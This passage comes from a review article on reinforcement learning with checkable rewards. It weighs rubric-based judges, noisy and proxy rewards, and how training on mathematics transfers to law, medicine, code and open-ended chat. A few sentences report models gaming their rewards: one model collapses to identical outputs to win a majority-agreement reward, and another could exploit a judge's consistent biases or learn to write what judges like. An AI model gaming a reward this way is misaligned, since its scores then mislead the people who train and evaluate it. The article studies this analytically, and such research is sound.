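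Documents are harder because nobody can run them. Jiang and colleagues tested a simple reward for reconstruction that counts the word sequences a response shares with the reference. Their 3-billion-parameter model scored 23.8 with this reward, compared with 26.7 when it directly imitated the same number of references. Good writers rarely choose the same words, so an excellent response can share very few sequences with the reference. Replacing the count with a model verifier would fix that, but then a model would judge every attempt.

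### A legal memo as an example

Suppose a baker rents a shop with a leaking roof. The landlord ignores her complaints, and she asks a lawyer whether she can end the lease. The lawyer's memo has to explain the law, apply it to her contract and advise her. Each method turns writing this memo into a different task.

| Method | What the model has to do | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Reach the lawyer's conclusion: she can leave after written notice and thirty days | The reasons, the risks, and whether leaving is wise |
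| Multiple choice | Pick the better of two memos | Writing one, and noticing a clause that both memos missed |
| Extracted points | Use the reference memo's keywords in the right order | Whether the memo says notice is necessary or unnecessary, and any argument the reference lacks |
| Rubric | Satisfy a judge on criteria such as "warns her not to withhold rent" | Whatever the rubric's author did not foresee |
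| Forecast | Give the probability that a court would release her from the lease | Advice that keeps her out of court, and the reasoning behind it |
| Rebuilding | Reproduce an old memo from the same case file | Any improvement on the original |

None of the six covers the lawyer's first step, which may be to ask the baker whether she wants to leave or just wants a dry shop. The client's real aim is fixed by the time anyone writes a reference, a rubric or a forecasting question.

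### Does a gradable task lose what made it valuable?

The memo supports the objection that making a task gradable removes the judgment that people pay for. If a lawyer's value lies in seeing which question matters, a model trained on questions somebody else has chosen doesn't practise that skill.

One reply is that an expert exercises the judgment once, when writing the reference or the rubric, and a model can then learn from it many times. The HealthBench results give this some support, since rubrics written from a reference answer did better than rubrics written without one. But the finer judgments in those rubrics had little effect. Removing the labels that mark criteria as essential or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. The models that wrote the rubrics may have been bad at deciding what mattered.

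A better reply is that a training task doesn't have to contain everything valuable about the real one. Zhang and colleagues' models practised choosing between responses and became better at writing them, if the model judges are right. Medical students learn from exams that leave out most of what doctors do. So the objection is stronger against using these checks to approve finished work than against using them in training, where the important question is how much of the learning carries over.

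To settle this question, experts would need to judge whole pieces of work from models trained with and without rubrics. Most studies instead test whether a model judge applies a rubric as an expert would.

*LexRubric* (2026) had three legal experts and a model judge mark responses to 50 legal tasks against the same criteria. The judge agreed with the experts on 79.36% of items, with a kappa of 0.589. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a test of the values that AI agents act on, a model judge matched three psychologists exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 items. When they disagreed, the judge most often gave full credit for a criterion that the psychologists considered only partly met.

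LLM judges are less dependable on long tasks. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested them on research reports and coding work and found substantial noise even in advanced models. Taking the majority of several verdicts helped, but each extra verdict helped less.

Model judges can also be consistent without being accurate. *Rubricon* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on 97.2% of criteria when it repeated the grading eight times, but this doesn't measure whether the verdicts were right. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), rewording rubrics for clarity without using human labels made model judges agree more with one another, but not more with people. *Xpertbench* (2026) warns that a judge may reward a style like its own instead of professional merit, and tries to correct this by showing the judge examples that experts have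 scored.

All these comparisons assume the rubric is sound. If it omits the clause that decides the baker's case, the lawyers and the model can agree on every item and still give high marks to a bad memo. Gunjal and colleagues came closer to testing whole responses by pairing practitioner-approved answers with deliberately altered versions. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had a rubric. But spotting a damaged answer is easier than choosing between two honest attempts.

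### How faulty can a check be?

A check that is sometimes wrong may still be good enough for training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) weakened the supervision in three ways while training small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles.

They trained on between 8 and 2,048 problems. With only 8, Qwen2.5-Math, which had already trained on a great deal of mathematics, gained 29.7 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Llama gained 10.8. The models differed most in how quickly they reached saturation, the point where the average training reward comes within 1% of its maximum. Llama took 55 steps and Qwen2.5-Math took 302. Almost all the improvement on new problems came before saturation, and Llama needed at least 512 training problems to improve substantially on new ones.

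To test noisy rewards, the researchers replaced the correct answer to some of the 2,048 problems with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most models did about as well as with clean data. The Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even with 70% wrong. Llama did worse once half the answers were wrong, as did the Qwen models on the graph puzzles.

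The researchers replaced the correct answers with two proxy rewards. One rewarded the model for being confident, and every model trained on it eventually collapsed. The other rewarded agreement with the majority of the model's own attempts, which helped only Qwen2.5-Math. Another Qwen model improved for a while, then began giving the same output every time, which guarantees agreement whether or not the answer is right.

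Rahman and colleagues found that the models that failed had often given correct answers with reasoning that didn't support them, a sign of memorising. They then tried to repair Llama before reinforcement learning. Training it on 43,500 worked solutions with full reasoning helped, but training it on the final solutions alone mostly did not. Training it first on 52 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text, then on the worked solutions, gave the best results. The repaired model learned in all three settings, including with 70% of the answers wrong.

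These results are encouraging for imperfect checks, but they come from small models on problems with right answers. They also make it harder to tell what the reward contributes. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which training with random rewards sometimes worked as well as training with correct ones. In *SARL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ignored the answers and rewarded only the shape of the model's reasoning. They grouped similar steps, mapped the links between groups as a network, and rewarded tight clusters joined by short paths. The average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 64.5 to 72.2, slightly above the 71.7 that the same training method reached with correct answers. A strong model may need only a weak training signal to use what it already knows.

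Open-ended work seems to need a more informative reward. When Jiang and colleagues gave their small model random rewards, its average on the open-ended benchmarks rose only from 9.6 to 11.0. It rose to 31.1 when the rewards came from keywords and style checks.

The kind of error probably matters more than the number of errors. Rahman and colleagues chose at random which problems got a wrong answer, and the mistakes on different problems had little in common, so a model could not earn rewards on all of them through one bad habit. A judge that gives full credit for half-met criteria, or favours its own style, makes the same mistake on every problem, and a model can learn to exploit it. *LexRubric*'s judge and the lawyers disagreed on one item in five, but the fact that this is below Rahman and colleagues' 30% does not show that the judge is safe to train on.

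## Does training on mathematics and code improve reasoning in other subjects?

Training on mathematics usually helps a model with code, and training on almost anything that has a checkable answer seems to help with mathematics. Scores in law and medicine have barely moved, and some scores in finance have fallen. Researchers disagree about how general the gains are, largely because they started with different models and measured the starting scores differently. A script can grade all the tests they used, even the legal ones, because each question has a right answer.

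### Eighteen open models

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, made the broadest comparison of existing models with their predecessors. They began with 466 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and kept 12 whose developers had used reinforcement learning and disclosed the training data. They added one more model and some larger versions, for a total of 18. They tested each model and the one it was built from on 16 benchmarks. Four cover mathematics, seven cover code, and five cover what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes medicine, law, finance and checking statements against a table.

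For each domain $\mathcal{D}$, the gain is the average change in accuracy, weighted by the size of each benchmark:

$$\Delta^{(\mathcal{D})} = \frac{\sum_{t\in\mathcal{D}} N_t R_t\,(A_t^{\text{after}} - A_t^{\text{before}})}{\sum_{t\in\mathcal{D}} N_t R_t}$$

Here $N_t$ is the number of problems in benchmark $t$, $R_t$ is the number of times the researchers ran it, and $A_t$ is accuracy.

On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains the models were trained on and fell by 3.19 points in other domains. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points on mathematics and 5.82 on code, but lost 0.27 on the knowledge-intensive tests. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains spread between subjects with similar reasoning patterns, such as mathematics and code, but not to law, finance or medicine.

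These averages deserve little weight because results vary so much across the 18 models. Eight got worse in the domain they were trained on, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of a coding model called Absolute Zero Reasoner gained 30.12 and 25.01 points in theirs. Without those two, the average change in the trained domain is about −0.2 points.

Even those two large gains may not reflect better reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 0.5% of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, while the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family solved 67.3%. The larger model is very unlikely to have been that much worse at Python. More likely, it gave its answers in a format the grading script could not read, and reinforcement learning corrected this.

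Comparing a released model with its predecessor measures the effect of everything that changed between them, not only reinforcement learning, and this seems to distort some of the losses as well as the gains. One model trained on mathematics and code fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact, which asks whether a statement about a table is true, though guessing would score about 50%. Another model rose from 2.9% to 56.2% on the 2024 AIME, although Hu and colleagues list following instructions as its only training domain, so its developers must have trained it in other ways too.

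### One subject at a time

For this reason Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiment. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning and used reinforcement learning to train three copies of it, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. The table gives accuracy (%) on ten of the 16 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on mathematics | Trained on code | Trained on knowledge |
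|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| MATH-500 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| HumanEval (short functions) | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| MBPP | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| BigCodeBench (longer programs) | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
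| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBen (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.13 points on mathematics and lost 1.81 across the other two domains combined. It improved on most of the code tests, so the loss came from the knowledge-intensive tests. The largest drop was on FinBen, while law scores hardly changed. All three copies scored lower on FinBen, whatever they had trained on, so a mismatch between mathematics and finance can't be the whole explanation.

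Hu and colleagues found that training on mathematics helped code more than training on code helped mathematics, and suggest that mathematical reasoning is more fundamental. But the training run on code may have gone badly. The copy of the model trained on code more than doubled its score on BigCodeBench, but it lost 12 points on HumanEval and fell from 5.2% to zero on programming-olympiad problems. The copy trained on mathematics beat it on five of the seven code benchmarks.

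The claim about similar reasoning patterns has some independent support. Hu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 of the test problems, and had another model label each step of its reasoning as, for example, planning, executing or verifying. They then measured how much the mix of steps differed between domains, with 0 meaning no difference. The difference was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge, and 0.69 between code and knowledge. This fits the results for code better than those for mathematics. Training on mathematics did not help on the knowledge tests, even though mathematics was not much further from knowledge than from code.

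**Longer training increased the losses outside mathematics.** In a further run on mathematics, Hu and colleagues tested the model every 100 steps. After 100 steps, it had gained 1.74 points on mathematics and lost 0.31 elsewhere. After 600 steps, or one pass through the data, it had gained 4.53 and lost 0.92. After 1,200 steps, it had gained 4.72 and lost 1.47, so the second pass added almost nothing on mathematics but still increased the losses elsewhere.

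The direction of this trend is more reliable than its size. The two runs on mathematics should match after one pass through the data, but they scored 87.1% and 72.6% on MATH-500. The longer run scored about 73% at every half-pass, which suggests that the researchers tested the two runs differently, not that training made the model worse at mathematics.

Hu and colleagues also report that the choice of starting model made no difference, because the gap between domains was about five points for both models they tried. But that gap does not measure transfer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained on the same mathematics problems, gained 6.47 points on mathematics and 1.41 points on everything else, which is weak transfer, whereas the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score outside mathematics fell.

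### The copy that got worse in its own subject

Oddly, practising on knowledge questions made the model worse at knowledge tests. Accuracy fell by 10.6 points on FinBen and 4.0 on MedQA and rose only on PubMedQA, even though the average reward rose by 71% during training. Two finance models among the 18 follow the same pattern, with accuracy on FinBen falling from 31.6% to 27.7% in one and from 69.5% to 65.9% in the other.

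Hu and colleagues explain this by the variety of such tasks, which share no template that a model could learn. That may be part of it, but their "knowledge" label also covers very different things. The training questions came from the exam dataset that Su and colleagues had assembled, after a filter had removed mathematics, code and questions of pure recall. Practising exam questions may not prepare a model for a benchmark on corporate finance, even if both count as knowledge.

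The check may also have been at fault, because the script rewarded an answer only if it matched the reference text. Su and colleagues had already found that a crude matching rule can make a poor reward outside mathematics. Hu and colleagues inspected a sample of rewards by hand and found that 97% of those for knowledge questions were correct. But if most attempts were wrong, a script that rejected nearly everything would also be right most of the time. The reward may have risen partly because the model learned to phrase its answers like the references.

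### Mathematics alone, on a larger model

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on about 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with a reward for the right answer. The other was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to reproduce worked solutions written by a stronger model. The researchers kept only the solutions that reached the right answer.

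One model practised mathematics through reinforcement learning, but not science, programming or healthcare. The training raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 13.0% to 55.7%. Its accuracy also rose from 42.6% to 57.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 29.7% to 40.6% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. On HeadQA, a healthcare exam, it rose only from 37.6% to 40.2%.

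To compare models, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. They first work out how much the score on each benchmark rose relative to the untrained model's score, then average over the $n$ benchmarks in a group:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{a_i}{u_i}-1\right)$$

Here $u_i$ and $a_i$ are the scores on benchmark $i$ before and after training. Then they divide the gain on other subjects by the gain on mathematics:

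$$\text{TI}_{\text{other}} = 100\times\frac{G_{\text{other}}}{G_{\text{math}}}$$

A positive value means that the other subjects also improved. The published value for reinforcement learning is 79.6, so the relative gain in other reasoning subjects was about four-fifths of the gain in mathematics. Reinforcement learning scored 29.3 on a separate index for tasks that need little reasoning, such as following formatting instructions. Across more than 20 existing models, those trained by reinforcement learning consistently scored higher than those trained by imitation.

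The index is fragile, though, because calculating it involves two divisions. ACPBench, a set of planning questions, accounts for 87% of the total relative gain in the other reasoning subjects. The untrained model scored 10.7% on it and the trained one 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%. But *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3% for the same untrained model. Using that score and leaving the other published figures unchanged reduces the index from about 84 to 14.

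That 84 is calculated from the published scores, which do not quite reproduce the published index of 79.6. The difference is larger for supervised fine-tuning, where the scores give about 86 but the published index is 68.6. That figure is also the model's ACPBench score, so it may be a copying error. On the recalculated figures, the index for other reasoning subjects does not favour reinforcement learning.

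The second division inflates the index when a model learns little mathematics. Huan and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on solutions written without long reasoning, and its index for other subjects was 741.5. Its relative gain on mathematics was only about 18%, so even a modest improvement in other subjects would produce a large index. The transfer ratio avoids this problem because both of its gains are on the same task.

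Reinforcement learning still beats supervised fine-tuning on raw scores. Supervised fine-tuning cut the LiveCodeBench score from 29.7% to 21.9% and the score on an instruction-following test from 69.2% to 42.3%, while reinforcement learning raised both. Some of the drop after supervised fine-tuning may only reflect a change in answer format. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up information, the fine-tuned model scored 2.3%, and in Cheng and colleagues' replication it scored zero. Guessing would score far higher, so these models had probably stopped answering in a form that the scoring script could read.

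### Puzzles and games

Puzzles make a good test of transfer because they require little factual knowledge and a program can generate them endlessly. *Reasoning Gym* (2025) describes a library of such tasks, each with its own verifier. The researchers trained a model on one category at a time and tested it on categories it had not trained on, running each evaluation three times. Training on algorithmic puzzles improved performance on algebra by 29.1% and on geometry by 22.3%. Training on games improved performance on algebra by 21.8% and on tasks labelled as cognition by 13.1%, although the model made little progress on the games themselves. All the tasks come from the same library, so the model may partly have learned the library's answer format.

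Transfer in the other direction is weaker. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. All four improved accuracy on MATH-500. Accuracy on science questions improved somewhat after training on other subjects, but accuracy on logic and puzzles hardly improved unless the model had practised them. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found a similar pattern across six domains. Mathematics, code and science benefited clearly from training on other domains, while logic, simulation and questions about tables gained little.

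The 2025 paper suggests that models already hold deep knowledge of mathematics, code and science, which almost any reinforcement learning can bring out. If so, a gain in mathematics after training on puzzles is poor evidence that training carries over to unfamiliar kinds of work. The paper also found that performance improved more readily on easy mathematics and code benchmarks than on hard ones, and it concludes that training on other domains is not enough to develop general, complex reasoning.

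In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics improved puzzle-solving but often reduced coding performance, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for code. Training on code helped an instruction-tuned model on most other subjects, but the untuned version did not show the same pattern. Cheng and colleagues also found that results differed between models on BoxNet, a task from the *Reasoning Gym* library. After training on mathematics, their Qwen model's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while that of Google's Gemma 3 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%.

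### Causal questions

These experiments all compare broad subjects, which differ in many ways. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) varied the type of question within one narrow task. In each problem, a model receives ten yes-or-no variables and a description of how each depends on others, and must work out a probability.

Suppose it rains with probability 0.2, and the grass gets wet with probability 0.9 if it rains and 0.3 if it doesn't. There are three types of question:

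- **Association:** The grass is wet. How likely is it that it rained? The answer is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or about 0.43.
- **Intervention:** Someone hoses the grass. How likely is it that it rained? The answer is still 0.2, because hosing the grass does not affect the weather.
- **Counterfactual:** The grass is wet. How likely is it that it would have been wet without rain? The model must first work out what probably happened, then recalculate. With the independence that Lu and colleagues assume, the answer is 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.3, or about 0.70.

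Lu and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on 8,000 questions of one type, then tested them on all three types. An exact algorithm supplied the correct probabilities. Four-fifths of the reward depended on matching them to within 0.01, and the rest on writing the answer in the right format. Lu and colleagues compared this training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to state the answer directly.

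When training and test questions were of the same type, reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning on association and intervention for the two larger models. It did worse on every type for the smallest model, and on counterfactuals for every model. When the training and test types differed, reinforcement learning did better for both larger models. The performance gap between training on the tested type and training on another type generally shrank as models grew, so larger models transferred more of what they learned between types. The 32-billion-parameter model did so with a third as many training steps.

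The smallest model failed because, before training, its attempts to work through the probabilities rarely succeeded. These attempts almost never earned a reward, so reinforcement learning had little to strengthen, and after training the model mostly guessed without calculating. On counterfactual questions, none of the models tried the standard method of building a second copy of the situation, and adding instructions for it to the prompt made little difference.

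Models that could already do some of the work did it better after training. The two larger models more often summed over one or two variables at a time instead of writing out one very large sum, and they made fewer errors applying the rules of probability. These counts come from a model judge, but Lu and colleagues agreed with it in 62 of the 70 cases they checked.

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is less informative because the fine-tuned model did not reason before answering and the other model did. On association and intervention questions, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model, which also reasoned first, beat the fine-tuned one.

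### Why the same training gives different results

Cheng and colleagues came closest to directly testing why the studies disagree. They used the mathematics data that Huan and colleagues had released to train Qwen3-14B-Base and a version of Gemma 3 12B that Google had already trained to follow instructions. Each run took 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem. The table shows accuracy (%) before and after reinforcement learning.

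| Benchmark | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| HeadQA | 37.6 → 40.2 | 36.1 → 37.0 | 39.2 → 38.7 |
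| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

Qwen improved at code, science and planning in both experiments, so those gains look real. It got slightly better at following instructions and recognising made-up information in one experiment and worse in the other, even though both used the same starting model and data. Gemma improved slightly on mathematics and got slightly worse on most other tests. On a test of using software tools, not shown in the table, Qwen fell from 30.9% to 22.7% and Gemma rose from 43.3% to 52.6%.

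The starting model probably explains much of this. A model that has only learned to predict text can gain a lot from learning to reason at length, which is useful in many subjects. A model that already reasons has less to learn, and what remains may be specific to mathematics. AIME scores before training roughly indicate how well each model already reasoned. Qwen3-14B-Base started at 13% or 14% and improved broadly. Hu and colleagues' model had about a tenth as many parameters but started at 27.9% because it had already learned to imitate R1, and it lost ground outside mathematics. Gemma started at 25.9% and changed little. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started at 4.4% and gained a little outside mathematics.

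That last result is also evidence against small size being the only cause, since Llama has only 3 billion parameters. But Lu and colleagues' smallest model also had 3 billion and could not learn the task at all. Transfer may be greatest for models that can already do some of the reasoning but rarely use it. This remains a hypothesis, because the four starting models differ in size, developer and earlier training, and no experiment here changed only one of these.

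The amount a model learns also matters. Huan and colleagues' model learned far more mathematics than Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model and also gained more on science and code. Hu and colleagues found the opposite when they trained longer. Both can be true if longer training first brings out general skills and then improves the model only in the training subject.

Scores on questions that depend mainly on knowing facts changed little, whatever the starting model. HeadQA scores changed by −0.5 to +2.6 points in the three runs above, and LegalBench scores by at most 0.5 points in Hu and colleagues' single-subject experiment. This is unsurprising, because solving equations does not teach a model case law or drug interactions. Because these questions mainly test factual knowledge, they provide limited evidence about paid work in law and health care, where a professional can look up a fact but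 still has to decide how it applies.

One of Cheng and colleagues' runs allows a rough estimate of the transfer ratio for code. They added 5,000 coding problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems and trained Qwen again. On LiveCodeBench, training on mathematics alone had raised accuracy by 5.9 points and training on the mixture raised it by 7.3, a ratio of about 0.8. On CodeContests, another set of competition problems, the gains were 2.6 and 9.2 points, a ratio of about 0.3. Both ratios are probably too high, since a model trained only on code might have gained more than the one trained on the mixture.

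The coding problems also helped with mathematics. The model trained on the mixture scored 46.2% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 33.1% for the model trained on mathematics alone. But mixing does not always help. When Hu and colleagues trained their small model on equal parts of mathematics, code and knowledge, it gained 1.91 points on code but lost 3.62 on mathematics and 2.17 on the knowledge tests. Their experiment gives no transfer ratio for law, finance and medicine, because training on knowledge questions produced no overall gain to divide by.

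## Does it improve open-ended work that has no right answer?

Training on mathematics can make a language model better at answering open-ended requests, but practising on such requests helps more. In the best experiments, which used small models, a model that had only learned to predict text improved roughly half as much from mathematics as from practising conversation. A model that could already hold a conversation improved very little from mathematics. Commercial systems have improved quickly at some open-ended professional work but still fail at other kinds. Their developers train them on checkable and open-ended tasks together, so outsiders can't tell from their scores how much of the improvement carried over from checkable tasks.

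### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

RLVR and RLHF usually differ in both the training prompts and the source of the reward, so if their results differ, either could be the cause. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated the two. (They are not the Yin and colleagues who compared exposure labels.)

They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 prompts each. The prompts came from three pools:

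- **Mathematics:** competition problems with known answers.
- **Web:** questions with known answers on many subjects, mostly science and engineering.
- **Chat:** requests with no reference answer, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project. Only 4.4% concern mathematics or statistics.

A script checked the mathematics answers, and a small verifier model checked the web answers. Yin and colleagues could also use a reward model with 8 billion parameters on these questions, because it could score a response to any prompt without a reference answer. Every run used the same learning algorithm and the same number of prompts, and took about three hours on eight graphics processors.

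They measured open-ended ability with two sets of requests. AlpacaEval 2 has 805, and a model judge compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins, adjusted for length because judges tend to favour longer answers. Arena-Hard has 500 requests and uses an older version of GPT-4 as the opponent. Qwen2-72B-Instruct judged both. The table gives scores in per cent.

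| Training prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Model verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
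| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

On mathematics and code, neither the prompts nor the reward made much difference. The copy trained on chat saw almost no mathematics and never saw a reference answer, yet it came within a point of the copy trained on mathematics with a verifier. Yin and colleagues sorted the wrong answers on MATH-500 and found that reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of all answers to about 20%, while formatting errors never exceeded 1.8%, so better formatting doesn't explain the improvement. Training on mathematics helped more on the hardest problems. Accuracy on three years of the AIME rose from 7.7% to 14.3% with the verifier and to 11.7% with chat, although those exams have only 90 problems in total.

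On the chat tests, both the prompts and the reward mattered. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when the prompts were mathematics problems and 12.7 points when they were web questions. Two good solutions to a competition problem differ in little except the final answer, so a reward model has little else to score, while answers to a question about history or business can also differ in clarity and completeness.

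Adding more checkable questions did not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, a released model trained on 230,000 web questions, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard, almost the same as the copy trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. Its developers used a different training recipe, so the comparison is loose, but a large effect of extra questions should still have been visible. In contrast, the AlpacaEval score of the copy trained on chat rose from 34.8% with 1,000 prompts to 46.4% with 3,000 and 61.2% with 5,000. The larger sets also meant more training steps, so longer training could explain the rise.

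### A transfer ratio for conversation

These results allow a direct estimate of the transfer ratio from mathematics to conversation. On AlpacaEval it is

$$t = \frac{29.9-4.3}{61.2-4.3} = \frac{25.6}{56.9} \approx 0.45$$

On Arena-Hard, the same calculation gives 37.7/52.9, or 0.71. In the other direction, training on chat produced 93% of the MATH-500 gain that training on mathematics did.

The difference between 0.45 and 0.71 comes mostly from measuring in percentage points. A model has to improve much more to go from winning 4% of comparisons to 14% than to go from 45% to 55%, so percentage points understate early progress, especially against a strong opponent. Chess ratings avoid this by using the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of games won. On that scale, the ratio for the 4-billion-parameter model is 0.63 on AlpacaEval and 0.68 on Arena-Hard.

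Yin and colleagues repeated the main runs on an 8-billion-parameter version of the same model and on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The table gives the ratios calculated from their scores.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, points | Arena-Hard, points | AlpacaEval, log-odds | Arena-Hard, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
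| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

For the two raw models, the ratio is roughly between a half and two-thirds. For the Llama model, which could already answer requests, mathematics training raised the AlpacaEval score from 20.8% to only 23.3%, while chat training raised it to 35.1%.

### How much of the ratio is really transfer?

A model trained only to predict text often fails to end its answers. On Arena-Hard, Qwen3-4B-Base hit the 4,096-token limit on 25.6% of requests before mathematics training and 3.2% after it. A response that rambles until it is cut off will usually lose, so a model that learns to finish its answers wins many more comparisons. Almost any reinforcement learning teaches this skill, which has little to do with mathematical reasoning.

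The timing of the gains fits this explanation. After a third of the training, the copy trained on mathematics had reached 27.2% on AlpacaEval. It gained less than three more points in the rest of the training, while the copy trained on chat rose from 42.4% to 61.2%. Measured in percentage points, the transfer ratio therefore fell from 0.60 to 0.45. If the copy trained on chat keeps improving while the verifier's effect has levelled off, the ratio will fall further with longer training.

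The Llama result is the most direct test, because that model had already learned to answer. It points to a much smaller ratio but isn't conclusive. Llama learned little mathematics from the verifier, moving from 43.6% to 46.8% on MATH-500, so it had less to carry over. It is also smaller than the Qwen models and comes from a different developer. A stronger instruction-tuned model might transfer more. Still, Llama could improve at conversation, since the same amount of chat training raised its Arena-Hard score by nearly 20 points. Developers of commercial systems start from models that can already chat, so Llama's ratio is probably closer to what they would see.

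The results also depend on which model judges the responses. With Qwen2-72B as the judge, a 4-billion-parameter model trained for three hours beat GPT-4 Turbo on 61% of requests. With Gemini 3.8 Flash judging the same responses, the figure was 21.9%. Yin and colleagues rescored three models with Gemini, and the ranking stayed the same, but the lead of chat training over mathematics training shrank from 31 points to 13 on AlpacaEval and from 15 to 8 on Arena-Hard.

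Yin and colleagues did not have Gemini rescore the starting model, so the ratio under the second judge is unknown. If the starting model scored $b$, the AlpacaEval ratio would be $(8.9-b)/(21.9-b)$, which falls as $b$ rises, so it can be at most 0.41, its value when $b$ is zero. On Arena-Hard the upper limit is 0.81, which is too high to rule out much.

The choice of judge could also make mathematics training look worse than it is. The reward model and the judges both learned from people's preferences, so chat training may partly teach a model to write what judges like, which would inflate the ratio's denominator. Length and formatting account for only a little of any such effect, since the chat-trained copy still led on Arena-Hard by 77.0% to 62.8% after an adjustment for both. Subtler habits of style could matter more, and no human experts judged the responses.

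All of these were single replies to single requests, and the models did not reason at length before answering. Recommending where to stay in Hong Kong is very different from writing the baker's legal memo, so the ratios are weak evidence about work that takes a professional several days.

### Mixing and ordering the two kinds of training

Yin and colleagues also ran the two kinds of training one after the other, which gave each model twice as much training as a single run. Training on mathematics and then chat produced the best MATH-500 score of any 4-billion-parameter run, 83.2%, but an AlpacaEval score of only 48.8%, compared with 61.2% from chat alone. Reversing the order gave 80.4% on MATH-500 and 52.2% on AlpacaEval. When web questions replaced mathematics in the second stage, the AlpacaEval score stayed at 60.4%.

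The results suggest that training on competition mathematics can undo part of what a model learned about conversation, at least by one measure. Yin and colleagues conclude that the order of training decides which gain the model keeps, but that seems too strong, because the model scored about 80% on Arena-Hard whether mathematics came first or second. A model trained on both kinds of prompt together, with one reward model for everything, scored 54.0% on AlpacaEval and kept the gains in mathematics.

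### Does reasoning help in conversation?

RLVR usually teaches a model to write out long reasoning before it answers. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested whether reasoning helps in conversation and whether a model can learn the skill from mathematics.

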